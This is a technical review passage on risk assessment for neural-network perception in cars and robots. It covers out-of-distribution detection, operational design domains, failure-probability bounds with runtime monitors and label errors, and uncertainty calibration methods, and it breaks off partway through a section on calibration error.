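# Out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimates in risk assessment for learned perception

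## Background: perception, distributions and risk targets

Many cars, aircraft and robots have a perception system that uses neural networks to identify objects, positions or classes in data from cameras and other sensors. Other software then steers or brakes based on the result. Engineers train a neural network by collecting labelled images and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The trained network returns an output for any image, even when that output is worthless. Engineers therefore add detectors that estimate, while the machine runs, whether an output can be trusted. Anyone putting such a machine into service has to work out how much these detectors lower the risk of harm.

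Often the network can't be replaced with a method that is better understood. In the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that in uncontrolled settings such as city streets, only deep networks can find pedestrians in colour images. The drawback they describe is that there is no full specification of what the network should do for every input, so its behaviour can't be checked against one.

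### What the network takes in and puts out

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a car that must stop at stop signs. A camera delivers each image to the software as a grid of numbers. If the network is an object detector, it returns a list of detections, each usually made up of a box around the object, a class label ("stop sign") and a confidence score. Developers choose a threshold for the score, and the software drops every detection below it. With a lower threshold, the software detects more of the real signs but also produces more false detections.

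The network can miss a sign (a false negative), report a sign that is not there (a false positive), or put the box in the wrong place. The tester decides how far off a box may be. The usual measure divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover, and most testers accept 0.5. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) required 0.7 for a network that finds runways during landing, and counted an image as failed if it had any false positive or false negative. The network failed on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic images with one runway each, a rate that depends on the scoring rule as well as the network.

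Only some of these errors are safety-related failures, meaning wrong perception outputs that could contribute to harm. In the stop-sign example, only a missed sign qualifies, because the function exists to make the car stop where it must. A falsely detected sign causes a needless stop, which Kläs and colleagues do not count. Another function, such as emergency braking on a motorway, might well need to emphasise false detections instead.

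### Training, test and operational distribution

A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. Developers train the network on images drawn from the training distribution, then measure its errors on separate images drawn from the test distribution. The operational distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in actual use, such as how often a car meets a stop sign at night, in rain or half hidden by a hedge. Software engineers call this the operational profile, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) argues that any reliability assessment should model it explicitly.

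Test images often come from the same collection as the training images, so test results overstate the network's performance. Dario and colleagues split their development images by runway, with 22 runways for training and five for validation, because pictures of one runway are so similar that a random split would have leaked training material into the validation set. A stop-sign test would have the same problem if successive frames from one approach to a junction were divided between the training and test sets.

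Operating conditions can differ from training conditions in several ways. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a network trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In a semantic shift, a known kind of object appears with unfamiliar attributes or in an unusual situation, such as pedestrians in winter clothes for a detector trained in summer, or an overturned truck. Novelty is more severe because the network has no correct output available. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network with no dog class.

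### Unfamiliar, out of bounds, or wrong

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which the developers intend the system to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. Whether the network gets an input wrong is a further matter, and it depends on the particular network. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a network's scope as the inputs on which its output equals the true answer,

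$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ the truth. Two networks trained on the same images will generally have different scopes.

Let the ODD be "public streets in Germany", as Kläs and colleagues do, and each property can occur without the other two:

- A German stop sign stands in the deep red light of a low sun, and no training image has such light. The network finds the sign anyway. The input is OOD, inside the ODD and correctly handled.
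- The car turns into a private factory yard with a stop sign at the gate. Sign and surroundings look just like those in the training images, and the network finds the sign. The input lies outside the ODD and is neither unfamiliar nor misread.
- A clean sign stands on an ordinary German street at noon, much like thousands in the training set, and the network returns nothing. The output is wrong although the input is in-distribution and inside the ODD.

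Real data show the same separations. Guérin and colleagues brightened the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, and still managed 80.4% at brightness factor 2, but only 37.9% at factor 4. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 published runway training images against their ODD and found about 64% inside it. They removed the rest, since a network trained on the full set would have had out-of-ODD images in its training distribution.

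A perfect OOD detector would thus raise a needless alarm at the red-lit sign and none at the noon sign, which is the dangerous one. Papers also differ in how they use the term. Dario and colleagues reserve "OOD" for inputs inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues use it more broadly, for a Chinese sign met by a car built for Europe (outside the ODD), a rare European sign with too few training images, and even a sign that the network failed to learn because of how its developers set up the training. The boundary is also unclear, since according to Guérin and colleagues only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. A detection rate for "OOD inputs" therefore means little unless one knows which images the testers counted as OOD.

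### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. A distant stop sign may cover so few blurred pixels that it looks identical to a different red sign, and more training images of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, for example when the training set contains very few signs of an old design.

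The most common formal version compares many candidate settings $\theta$ of the network that all fit the training data:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y|x)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[p(y|x,\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta\,|\,x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $y$ is the label, $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to each label, and the entropy $H$ measures how evenly that probability is spread. The last term, the mutual information $I$, measures how much the candidates' predictions differ. For example, if two equally plausible candidates both assign a 50% chance to a stop sign, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one assigns 100% and the other 0%, the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

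Researchers dispute the division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, so the classification depends on the modeller. For example, a camera with a longer lens could make a blurred sign readable, removing noise that had looked irreducible. Researchers also disagree about the case of two candidates that are each certain but contradict each other. *Position* (2025) notes that epistemic uncertainty in this case is maximal under measures based on disagreement but nearly zero under a rival set of axioms, since only two candidates remain.

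Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. In his construction, all training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, but the label to be predicted is in a second region, where an unknown bit determines it. Under the formula for epistemic uncertainty, all the uncertainty about that label is epistemic. More data from the first region would not reduce it, although a single observation from the second would remove it entirely. Similarly, no number of photographs taken before a country redesigns its stop sign will reveal the new design, but one photograph of the new sign will.

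A more important warning for risk assessment comes from *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), which objects to treating a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy. The uncertainty is computed from the model's own assumptions, so how often the model errs in the world has to be measured separately.

### What a quantitative risk assessment asks

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a car entering a junction without stopping. For each hazard the assessor estimates how often it occurs and how severe the harm is when it does:

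$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\text{hazards}} \text{frequency} \times \text{expected harm per occurrence}$$

The last step compares the result with a target. Kläs and colleagues name two criteria for setting a numerical target. Minimum Endogenous Mortality limits the added risk of death based on the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Positive Risk Balance requires, roughly, that the machine cause less harm than the human drivers it replaces. They pair the target with a duty to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, because a developer might otherwise meet a lenient target and skip cheap improvements.

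Engineers then divide the target for the whole function among its parts. Each part's share is a probability of failure per demand if it acts on demand, like stop sign recognition, or a failure rate per hour if it runs continuously, like collision avoidance. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, the network may miss a stop sign without warning with a probability of at most 0.002. At that limit, a car that passed ten stop signs a day would miss one without warning about every fifty days. Most of these misses would hurt nobody, because harm also requires crossing traffic and the failure of any other safeguards in the car.

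### Why a fixed program can have a failure probability

A trained network in a fixed state gives the same output for the same image every time. For this reason, safety standards have set numerical failure targets for whole safety functions but not for software, whose faults are systematic. The objection to giving software a failure probability came up in an exchange among safety engineers, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, where Tudor (2015) insisted that the environment, not the software, is random. Papadopoulos compared software to a thrown die, arguing that physics fixes the outcome but probability is still the best, and sometimes the only, way to reason about it.

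Tudor is right about where the randomness lies, and that tells us how to define the number. Let $P(x)$ be the share of input $x$ in the operational distribution within the ODD. The probability of a safety-related failure inside the ODD is

$$p_f = \sum_x P(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the network fails on } x],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each bracket is fixed and only the choice of $x$ is random. Suppose a network misses 1 stop sign in 1,000 by day and 50 in 1,000 at night. For a car that meets a tenth of its signs at night, $p_f$ is 0.0059. For one that meets half of them at night it is 0.0255, more than four times as high, with not a single number in the network changed. Another participant in the 2015 exchange drew the extreme conclusion: if a program succeeds on at least one input and fails on at least one, a suitable mix of inputs can give it any reliability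 from 0% to 100%.

A failure probability therefore applies only to a particular network under a particular operational distribution, and it no longer holds if either changes. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* shows that, for conventional software, nearly 500,000 operating hours without a failure support a claim of 100,000 failure-free hours at 99% confidence, but only if the software and its input distribution stay exactly the same throughout. Developers routinely break that condition when they retrain a perception network every few months or extend a service to a new city.

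### Monitors, fallbacks and the safety case

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the perception output should be used. It may check the ODD (a satellite position shows that the car has left Germany), compare the input with the training data, or detect signs of an error inside the network or in its output. The miss rate is the share of cases needing an alarm that don't raise one, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that do. Dario and colleagues ran all three kinds of monitor in series on their runway images. The monitors reduced unflagged failures from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but they also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31.1% of the total. These figures give a miss rate of about 52% and a false-alarm rate of about 39%.

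The fallback is what the system does after an alarm. Kläs and colleagues mention slowing down, asking the driver to take over, or switching to a second, less capable algorithm with proven safety. For mobile robots, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) lists a fail-safe mode or a handover to a human operator. The residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, including alarms and fallbacks, and it has to meet the target.

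Developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument holds only within the system's operational design domain (ODD). Hodge and colleagues add that developers must maintain the safety case for as long as the system operates, and that the system should log any breach of its safety requirements while operating, because a breach can invalidate the case.

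## The risk equation and the quantities it needs

A wrong perception output leads to harm only if the machine acts on it. The quantity to estimate is therefore the probability $R$ that the network has a safety-related failure and no monitor raises an alarm. Like the failure probability $p_f$, $R$ is defined per demand. A demand is one occasion on which the function has to act, such as encountering a stop sign.

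### Deriving the bound

Each demand arises either inside or outside the ODD. Let $p_o$ be the probability that it arises outside. The law of total probability then gives

$$R = (1-p_o)\,P(\text{failure, no alarm}\,|\,\text{inside}) + p_o\,P(\text{failure, no alarm}\,|\,\text{outside}).$$

Inside the ODD, the network fails with probability $p_f$ and the monitor catches a fraction $d_f$ of the failures, which leaves $p_f(1-d_f)$. Outside the ODD, nobody has a usable failure rate. There are infinitely many possible inputs out there, and no test set could represent them, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, namely that the network fails on every one. All that counts then is the chance $1-d_o$ that no monitor notices the exit from the ODD. The result is an upper bound:

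$$R \le p_f(1-p_o)(1-d_f) + p_o(1-d_o)$$

The worst-case assumption is often far too pessimistic. French stop signs are red octagons with the word STOP, like German ones, and a network trained in Germany would probably find most of them. But for the risk estimate to reflect this, the developer has to widen the ODD to include France and add French images to the test set. Each French sign then enters the estimate with a measured failure rate of perhaps 0.002 instead of 1.

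The bound assumes that the fallback always works, so it counts every alarm as harmless. It also has no term for false alarms. A monitor that raised an alarm at every image would have $d_f = d_o = 1$ and therefore $R = 0$, but the car would always be in its fallback. So an estimate of $R$ means little unless the developer also reports the acceptance rate, the share of inputs whose output the machine uses.

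### Where each value comes from

The value of $p_f$ comes from test data. For the stop-sign function, the test set needs only images with stop signs, since a miss is the only failure that counts. The tester enters an upper confidence bound into the equation, not the observed share of misses. At a confidence of 0.9999, this bound falls below the true rate in at most 1 test in 10,000. This holds only if the images represent the ODD, have correct labels, and were never used for training or tuning. Even a network that never misses a sign must be tested on 4,601 images to show that $p_f$ is at most 0.002 at this confidence, and on about 9.2 million to show that it is at most one in a million.

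To estimate $p_o$, Kläs and colleagues would use data on where vehicles have driven, the images they recorded, and how often sign designs have changed. Because statistics alone are rarely enough, they also ask for expert estimates that are pessimistic enough for the stated confidence. They let $p_o$ rise over time, because signs, buildings and road users keep changing after the developers have fixed the ODD. A claim about $R$ is therefore valid only until $p_o$ exceeds the value used in the calculation.

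$p_o$ is the share of demands that fall outside the ODD, but fleet records usually give time or distance, so it is easy to measure $p_o$ in the wrong unit. For example, if a car drives 1% of its distance abroad, where stop signs are three times as dense, about 3% of the stop signs it encounters are foreign.

To estimate $d_f$, the tester runs the monitor on a representative sample of the network's failures and counts the alarms. A better network produces fewer failures to test the monitor on. A network with a failure probability of 0.002 produces about 200 failures in 100,000 images, and one with a failure probability of 0.0002 produces about 20. Even if the monitor caught all 20, the tester could conclude only that $d_f$ is at least 0.63, at a confidence of 0.9999.

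The last quantity, $d_o$, is the hardest to get because nobody has a representative sample of inputs from outside the ODD. It is easier to get when a simple measurement defines the boundary. For example, if the ODD is limited to Germany, a satellite position shows whether the car has left it, and records of how often such positions are wrong give a defensible detection rate for that kind of exit.

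### The stop-sign calculation

Kläs and colleagues set a target of $R \le 0.002$ at a confidence of 0.9999 and assume a test set of 100,000 images with stop signs. If the car never leaves the ODD and has no monitor, $R$ equals $p_f$. They calculate that the network then passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs, although an exact binomial test would also accept 149. A network that failed at exactly the target rate would miss about 200 signs, so requiring such high confidence lowers the number of allowed misses by roughly 50.

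Now suppose that 1 in 2,000 demands arises outside the ODD, so $p_o = 0.0005$. With the assumption of certain failure, these demands use up a quarter of the target, and the allowed $p_f$ falls to

$$\frac{0.002 - 0.0005}{1 - 0.0005} \approx 0.0015.$$

A monitor for failures inside the ODD partly offsets this loss. In the example it catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%. Because the sample is so small, the lower confidence bound is only 0.30. Using this bound as $d_f$ in the equation raises the allowed $p_f$ to about 0.0021.

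The last addition is the satellite position check. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of all demands outside the ODD arise because the car has left Germany, and that the check detects 99% of these. If no other kind of exit is counted as detected, $d_o$ is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the allowed $p_f$ becomes 0.0025. Each row of the table keeps everything from the rows above it. The miss counts come from a binomial test at the same confidence.

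| What the estimate includes | Allowed $p_f$ | Misses allowed in 100,000 images | Allowed test bound on $p_f$ with 0.1% label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 |
| Demands outside the ODD | 0.0015 | about 106 | 0.0005 |
| Monitor for failures | 0.0021 | about 161 | 0.0011 |
| Check of satellite position | 0.0025 | about 192 | 0.0015 |

The 200 failures in the monitor test are the number expected at the target rate, but a network that produced that many would not pass. With 200 misses in 100,000 images, the upper bound on $p_f$ is about 0.0026, which is above every limit in the table. A passing network would produce fewer failures for testing the monitor, so the monitor's credit would be slightly lower.

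### Label errors

The last column deals with mistakes in the test data. An annotator overlooks a sign half hidden by a hedge, the network overlooks it too, and the test records a correct answer. Kläs and colleagues expect such coincidences, because images that are hard to label are often hard for the network as well. They therefore assume that every label error hides a failure:

$$p_f \le p_{f,\text{test}} + p_l$$

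Here $p_{f,\text{test}}$ is the failure probability according to the labels, and $p_l$ is the probability of a wrong label. Developers can estimate $p_l$ by having several people label the same images and comparing the results. With one wrong label in 1,000, label errors alone account for half of the target, and the simplest version of the test allows fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149.

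The allowed values in the lower rows of this column are still somewhat too high. Kläs and colleagues apply the monitor's 30% catch rate to all failures, including those hidden by wrong labels. But the tester measured that rate only on failures that were visible from the labels, and the hidden ones are by assumption the hard cases. If the monitor catches none of the hidden failures, the allowed values in the last two rows drop from 0.0011 and 0.0015 to about 0.0007 and 0.0011.

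Label errors also limit how low a failure probability a test can demonstrate. If one label in 1,000 may hide a failure, no number of test images will bring the bound on $p_f$ below 0.001. A developer who needs a bound of one in a million would need labels accurate to about one in a million, and few image collections are close to that accurate.

### Two weak points in the calculation

The formula that Kläs and colleagues use differs slightly from the bound derived above. They subtract the caught failures as $p_f d_f$, although failures inside the ODD can occur only in the share $1-p_o$ of demands. The correct amount is $p_f d_f(1-p_o)$. Their result is therefore too low by

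$$p_f\, d_f\, p_o \approx 0.0021 \times 0.30 \times 0.0005 \approx 3 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 3 in 10 million, which makes no difference to the stop-sign example. It would matter for a machine that often leaves its ODD. Take a delivery robot with $p_o = 0.1$ and a monitor with $d_f = 0.9$. In the uncorrected formula, the contribution from inside the ODD is $p_f(1 - 0.1 - 0.9) = 0$, however bad the network is. The correct contribution is $0.09\,p_f$. (The paper also simplifies one intermediate expression to $1 - p_f(1-p_o)$ where it should be $1-(1-p_f)(1-p_o)$. This looks like a slip in writing, since the numbers don't depend on it.)

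The stated confidence of 0.9999 is a more serious problem. The final estimate combines bounds on four quantities, each of which may be wrong with a probability of 0.0001. In the worst case these probabilities add up, and the joint confidence is only 0.9996. Requiring a confidence of 0.999975 for each bound would restore the joint figure to 0.9999, and the tests would change little. A test against a limit of 0.002, for example, would allow about 144 misses instead of 149. But $p_o$ rests partly on expert judgement, and nobody can check whether an expert's pessimistic estimates hold in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, so the confidence of 0.9999 applies only to the sampling of test images and failures.

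### When the out-of-ODD term dominates

In the completed stop-sign example, failures inside the ODD contribute about 0.00175 to $R$ and demands outside it about 0.00025, so a developer who wants to lower $R$ should work on the network or its failure monitor.

With stricter targets the balance reverses. Suppose the target is one in a million and one demand in 1,000 arises outside the ODD. Even with a perfect network inside the ODD, the second term has to meet the target alone:

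$$0.001\,(1-d_o) \le 0.000001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_o \ge 0.999$$

The monitor may miss at most one ODD exit in 1,000, and missing that many would use up the whole target, leaving no allowance for failures inside the ODD. With $d_o = 0.495$, as in the stop-sign example, the second term would be about 500 times the target. If the monitor caught 99% of exits, the term would still be ten times the target.

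In general, $d_o$ must be at least $1 - T/p_o$ for a target $T$ below $p_o$. Making exits from the ODD rarer lowers this minimum. If an operator lowers $p_o$ to 1 in 100,000 by keeping the vehicles on approved roads, a detection rate of 0.9 is enough. Extending the ODD also helps, provided that the developers can test the network in the added territory. Better training images, a larger network, and a better monitor for errors inside the ODD don't change the minimum. For strict targets, an estimate of $R$ depends mostly on how often the machine encounters conditions that its developers did not plan for, and what fraction of those encounters it detects.

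### Leaving the ODD and looking unfamiliar

An OOD detector's benchmark score does not measure $d_o$, because $d_o$ is how often the monitor detects an exit from the ODD and the detector only measures how little an input resembles the training data.

Hodge and colleagues' example traffic signs show where each alarm would count. An alarm at the Chinese sign, which is outside the ODD, contributes to $d_o$. If the network misses the rare European sign, the miss counts toward $p_f$ and an alarm contributes to $d_f$. The same applies to the sign that the network failed to learn. However, that sign may look entirely familiar, in which case an OOD detector would not be expected to flag it. An alarm at an unfamiliar sign that the network reads correctly lowers neither term.

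An OOD detector can therefore count towards $d_f$, like any other monitor. The tester collects the network's failures inside the ODD and counts how many trigger the detector. To estimate $d_o$, the tester would need a sample of inputs from outside the ODD, which is missing. Kläs and colleagues still recommend installing OOD detectors as a last line of defence against unanticipated problems, but they consider it questionable to count them in the estimate. That seems right, since a detector may prevent accidents even if nobody can quantify its effect.

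Some research leaves out the second term. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor for perception errors and tests it on a scenario with a stopped car ahead. The researchers assume that another monitor handles exits from the ODD. This is a legitimate way to divide the problem, but the results can support a value only for $d_f$. Anyone who uses such a monitor in a safety case still has to get $p_o(1-d_o)$ from another source.

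### Weighting failures by the operational distribution

A single test set gives the right $p_f$ only if it contains each kind of image in the same proportion as in actual use. Developers often collect images in balanced numbers instead, so that the network also learns the rare cases.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how much a single number can hide. They trained an object detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, and sorted the validation images by weather and time of day. Overall, the detector found 65% of 24,650 persons. In clear daylight it also found 65%, on rainy nights 58%, and in fog at dawn or dusk only 5 of 22 persons. If a tenth of the people whom a fleet meets appeared in such fog, the overall share of missed persons would rise from 35% to about 39%. (This share is not yet $p_f$, since it includes people who are too far away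 to matter.)

With only 22 persons, the true detection rate in this fog could be anywhere between about 8% and 45% at 95% confidence. Herd and colleagues account for this by estimating the rate and its uncertainty separately for each situation, then weighting the estimates by how often each situation occurs. Their combined detection rate was the same as the pooled one, because both came from the same images, but its uncertainty was about 21 times as large. The pooled figure looked precise only because it ignored how little evidence there was for some situations and the uncertainty about how often each one occurs. The method depends on sorting the images correctly. When the researchers deliberately moved some clear-day results into the fog group, the fog estimate visibly improved, because there was so little real fog data to dilute them.

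A much finer division appears in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, where Zhao and colleagues split the whole space of possible inputs into small cells:

$$p_f = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

$Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls into cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the network's failure rate within that cell. This is the definition of $p_f$ from the background section with cells in place of single inputs. To calculate it, the researchers proceed as follows:

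- They make the cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The data support this, since images with different labels tend to lie a certain minimum distance apart.
- They estimate $Op_i$ from a sample of operational inputs by placing a smooth bump on each one and adding up the bumps. The sample needs no labels, so a fleet could collect it cheaply.
- They draw random inputs from each cell and count how often the network gets them wrong, which gives $\lambda_i$.
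- They add up the products, along with the variances of the estimates.

In an artificial problem with points in a square divided into 62,500 cells, the network had a test error of 1.8%. The plain average of the failure rates over all cells was 0.30%, and the weighted estimate was 0.49%. The weighted estimate is higher because inputs are densest near the boundary between the two classes, where the network makes most of its errors.

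The printed variance and upper confidence bound for this result are inconsistent. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, so the printed variance of 0.000004 gives an upper bound of about 0.0088, but the printed bound is 0.0049. Either the variance column contains standard deviations, or the bound is too low by almost half.

A deeper problem is how to determine the correct label for cells without any data. Zhao and colleagues use the network's own votes, assuming it does better than chance in every cell. If the network consistently mistakes one kind of sign for another throughout a region with no labelled images, its estimated failure rate there is zero. They acknowledge that such regions would have to be found by a separate method, or that people would have to label more images. This is a worrying gap in a safety estimate, because one would most expect systematic errors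 in unexplored regions.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of values that describe an input. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers compressed each image to 16 numbers and tested only the 23,000 most probable cells. At 6.74 seconds per cell, this took around 43 hours of computing. The weighted failure rate was 23.4%, compared with a test error of 8.5%, because the method also tests the network on slightly altered versions of the images.

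When there aren't enough resources to test every cell, Zhao and colleagues suggest assuming a worst-case failure rate of 1 for the untested ones, as Kläs and colleagues do outside the ODD. If the tested cells cover 99% of the operational distribution, the remaining 1% adds 0.01 to $p_f$, which is five times the stop-sign target. The alternative is to assign the untested cells the average failure rate of the tested ones, but that means assuming that rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

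Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to test randomly selected regions rather than the most probable ones. They tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a small ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. For the underwater vehicle, training the network to withstand small deliberate changes to its images improved the estimated reliability. For the ground robot, the same kind of training lowered the average precision on ordinary test images from 0.98 to 0.81, and they warn that such a loss can make the network less reliable overall.

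Developers can update all these weighted estimates when the system's use changes. If a service expands to a foggier city, they can replace the weights and keep the failure rates, as long as the network behaves the same way within each situation. With a single pooled $p_f$, they would have to repeat the test. For images from real roads, a few dozen situations with their own failure counts are probably more useful at present than thousands of cells, which give a finer picture but depend too much on labels that nobody has checked.

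### From demands to hours, and from failures to harm

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses both kinds of target, per demand and per hour. With $\nu$ demands per hour, the conversion is

$$\text{unflagged failures per hour} = \nu R.$$

A car that passes ten stop signs in two hours of driving has $\nu = 5$ per hour. At $R = 0.002$, it misses a sign without warning 0.01 times per hour, or once in 100 hours. This long-run average remains correct when failures come in clusters, for example when a driver spends a week abroad and every demand that week lies outside the ODD. However, the usual formula for the probability of completing a trip of $n$ demands without a failure, $(1-R)^n$, assumes that demands fail independently.

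The conversion goes wrong if the tester counts each image as a demand. A camera that records 30 images per second produces 108,000 per hour, and multiplying by 0.002 would give 216 failures per hour. In most of these, the network would miss the object in one image but find it in the images before and after, so the miss would do no harm. But whatever hides a sign in one image usually hides it in the next. The probability of missing a sign in five images in a row would be about 3 in 100 trillion if the misses were independent, but 0.002 if they always occurred together. The test therefore has to use the same unit as the risk estimate, such as one complete approach to a junction.

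Severity is absent from $R$ and enters only now, as the expected harm per failure. It would be convenient to multiply the average failure probability by the average harm, but this works only if failures are no more common where they are more harmful. With situations $s$ that make up shares $w_s$ of all demands, the safer form is

$$\text{risk per hour} = \nu \sum_s w_s\, R_s\, h_s,$$

where $R_s$ is the probability of an unflagged failure in situation $s$ and $h_s$ the expected harm that follows from one.

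Suppose that 90% of stop signs stand at quiet junctions, where the network misses 1 in 1,000 and a miss leads to a collision with probability 0.001. The other 10% stand at busy junctions, where parked lorries often hide the sign. There the network misses 11 in 1,000, and a miss leads to a collision with probability 0.1. The network's average miss rate is 0.002, which meets the target. Multiplying that rate by the collision probability averaged over all signs gives about 2 collisions per 100,000 signs, but adding up the collisions expected at each type of junction gives about 11.

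Developers can also work backward from a tolerable amount of harm to a limit on the network's errors. Dong and colleagues do this for the underwater vehicle with a fault tree, a diagram that links component failures to one dangerous event for the whole system. In their tree, that event is the vehicle coming too close to a pipeline or cable it should inspect. One path to the event starts with a misclassified object and runs through the obstacle avoidance and path planning software. Given a tolerable probability for the event, the tree gives a limit on how often the network may misclassify an object. The researchers wanted to base the tolerable probability on the record of the human divers and remote operators who do such inspections now, but they warned that there may be too little historical data on their performance.

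## Uncertainty estimates as probabilities of error

Most uncertainty estimates are not failure probabilities, and a risk estimate that treats them as such can be far too low. For example, if a network reports a stop sign with confidence 0.98, the chance that the output is wrong may not be 2%. If confidence did give the probability of error, developers could estimate $p_f$ without labelled test images by averaging the error probabilities over a fleet's recordings.

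An uncertainty estimate can enter the risk equation only if it is the probability of a specific failure and is valid on the operational distribution. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) defines uncertainty as the probability of a specific failure, because nobody can interpret the number otherwise. In the paper's example, the failure is misclassifying a traffic sign. A low probability of that failure is not evidence that the car has estimated the distance to the sign correctly.

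Let $u(x)$ be the estimated probability of failure on input $x$. The estimate is valid if, among all operational inputs that receive the same value $q$, a share $q$ fails:

$$P(\text{failure}\,|\,u(x)=q) = q \quad \text{for every } q$$

The average of $u(x)$ over the operational distribution then equals $p_f$. An estimate can therefore be valid for one car and wrong for another. The network in the background section missed far more stop signs at night than by day. For this network, an estimator that returned 0.0059 for every sign would be valid for the car that meets a tenth of its signs at night, but too low by a factor of four for the car that meets half of them at night.

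Testers cannot check a single estimate, because the output is either right or wrong. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) points out that they can only compare estimates with the errors over a set of outputs. The result therefore depends on the set they choose.

### How the estimators work

A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

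$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary softmax ($T=1$) turns scores of 4, 1 and 0 for "stop sign", "yield sign" and "speed limit" into 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the largest serves as the confidence. These values add up to 1, but they need not match how often each label is correct. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) call such outputs "preference values" in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* and warn that they tend to be overconfident because they come from the training data.

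Temperature scaling corrects the confidence after training. The developer leaves the network unchanged and chooses $T$ so that the probabilities fit a separate set of labelled images. With $T=2$, the confidence in the example drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the accuracy doesn't either. But the same $T$ applies to all images, so it can't correct a network that is overconfident in fog and underconfident in sunshine. Platt scaling adds an offset to the score, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function from old confidence to new.

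A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting values. If three copies assign 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 to "stop sign", the ensemble's confidence is 0.78. Monte Carlo dropout produces similar variation with one network by running the same image through it several times with different units randomly switched off. Both methods multiply the computing time, and an ensemble also multiplies the memory. Neither comes with a statistical guarantee, a limitation that *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) notes for ensembles and related Bayesian methods.

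An evidential network needs only one run. For each of $K$ classes it outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, which works roughly like a count of similar examples. The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the class probabilities themselves:

$$p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{S}, \qquad \text{evidential uncertainty} = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S=\sum_k (e_k+1)$$

With two classes and no evidence for either, both probabilities are 0.5 and the evidential uncertainty is 1. With evidence of 99 for each, both probabilities are still 0.5, but the uncertainty is only 0.01. If those probabilities are right, the network picks the wrong class half the time. The uncertainty of 0.01 reflects the amount of evidence, and using it as the probability of error would understate that probability by a factor of 50.

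For positions and box sizes, a network can output a variance $\sigma^2$ along with each value. During training, a coordinate with error $e$ contributes the loss

$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma^2 = e^2$. Over many similar inputs, the network thus learns to output their mean squared error. To get a failure probability from this, the developer needs an error limit and an assumption about how the errors spread. Suppose a pedestrian's position may be off by at most 1 m, and the network outputs $\sigma = 0.5$ m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 4.6% of them exceed the limit. If their real spread is twice the predicted one, 32% do.

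### Calibration error, Brier score and log-likelihood

Let $c_i$ be the confidence that output $i$ is correct, and let $k_i$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts $n$ outputs into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct outputs:

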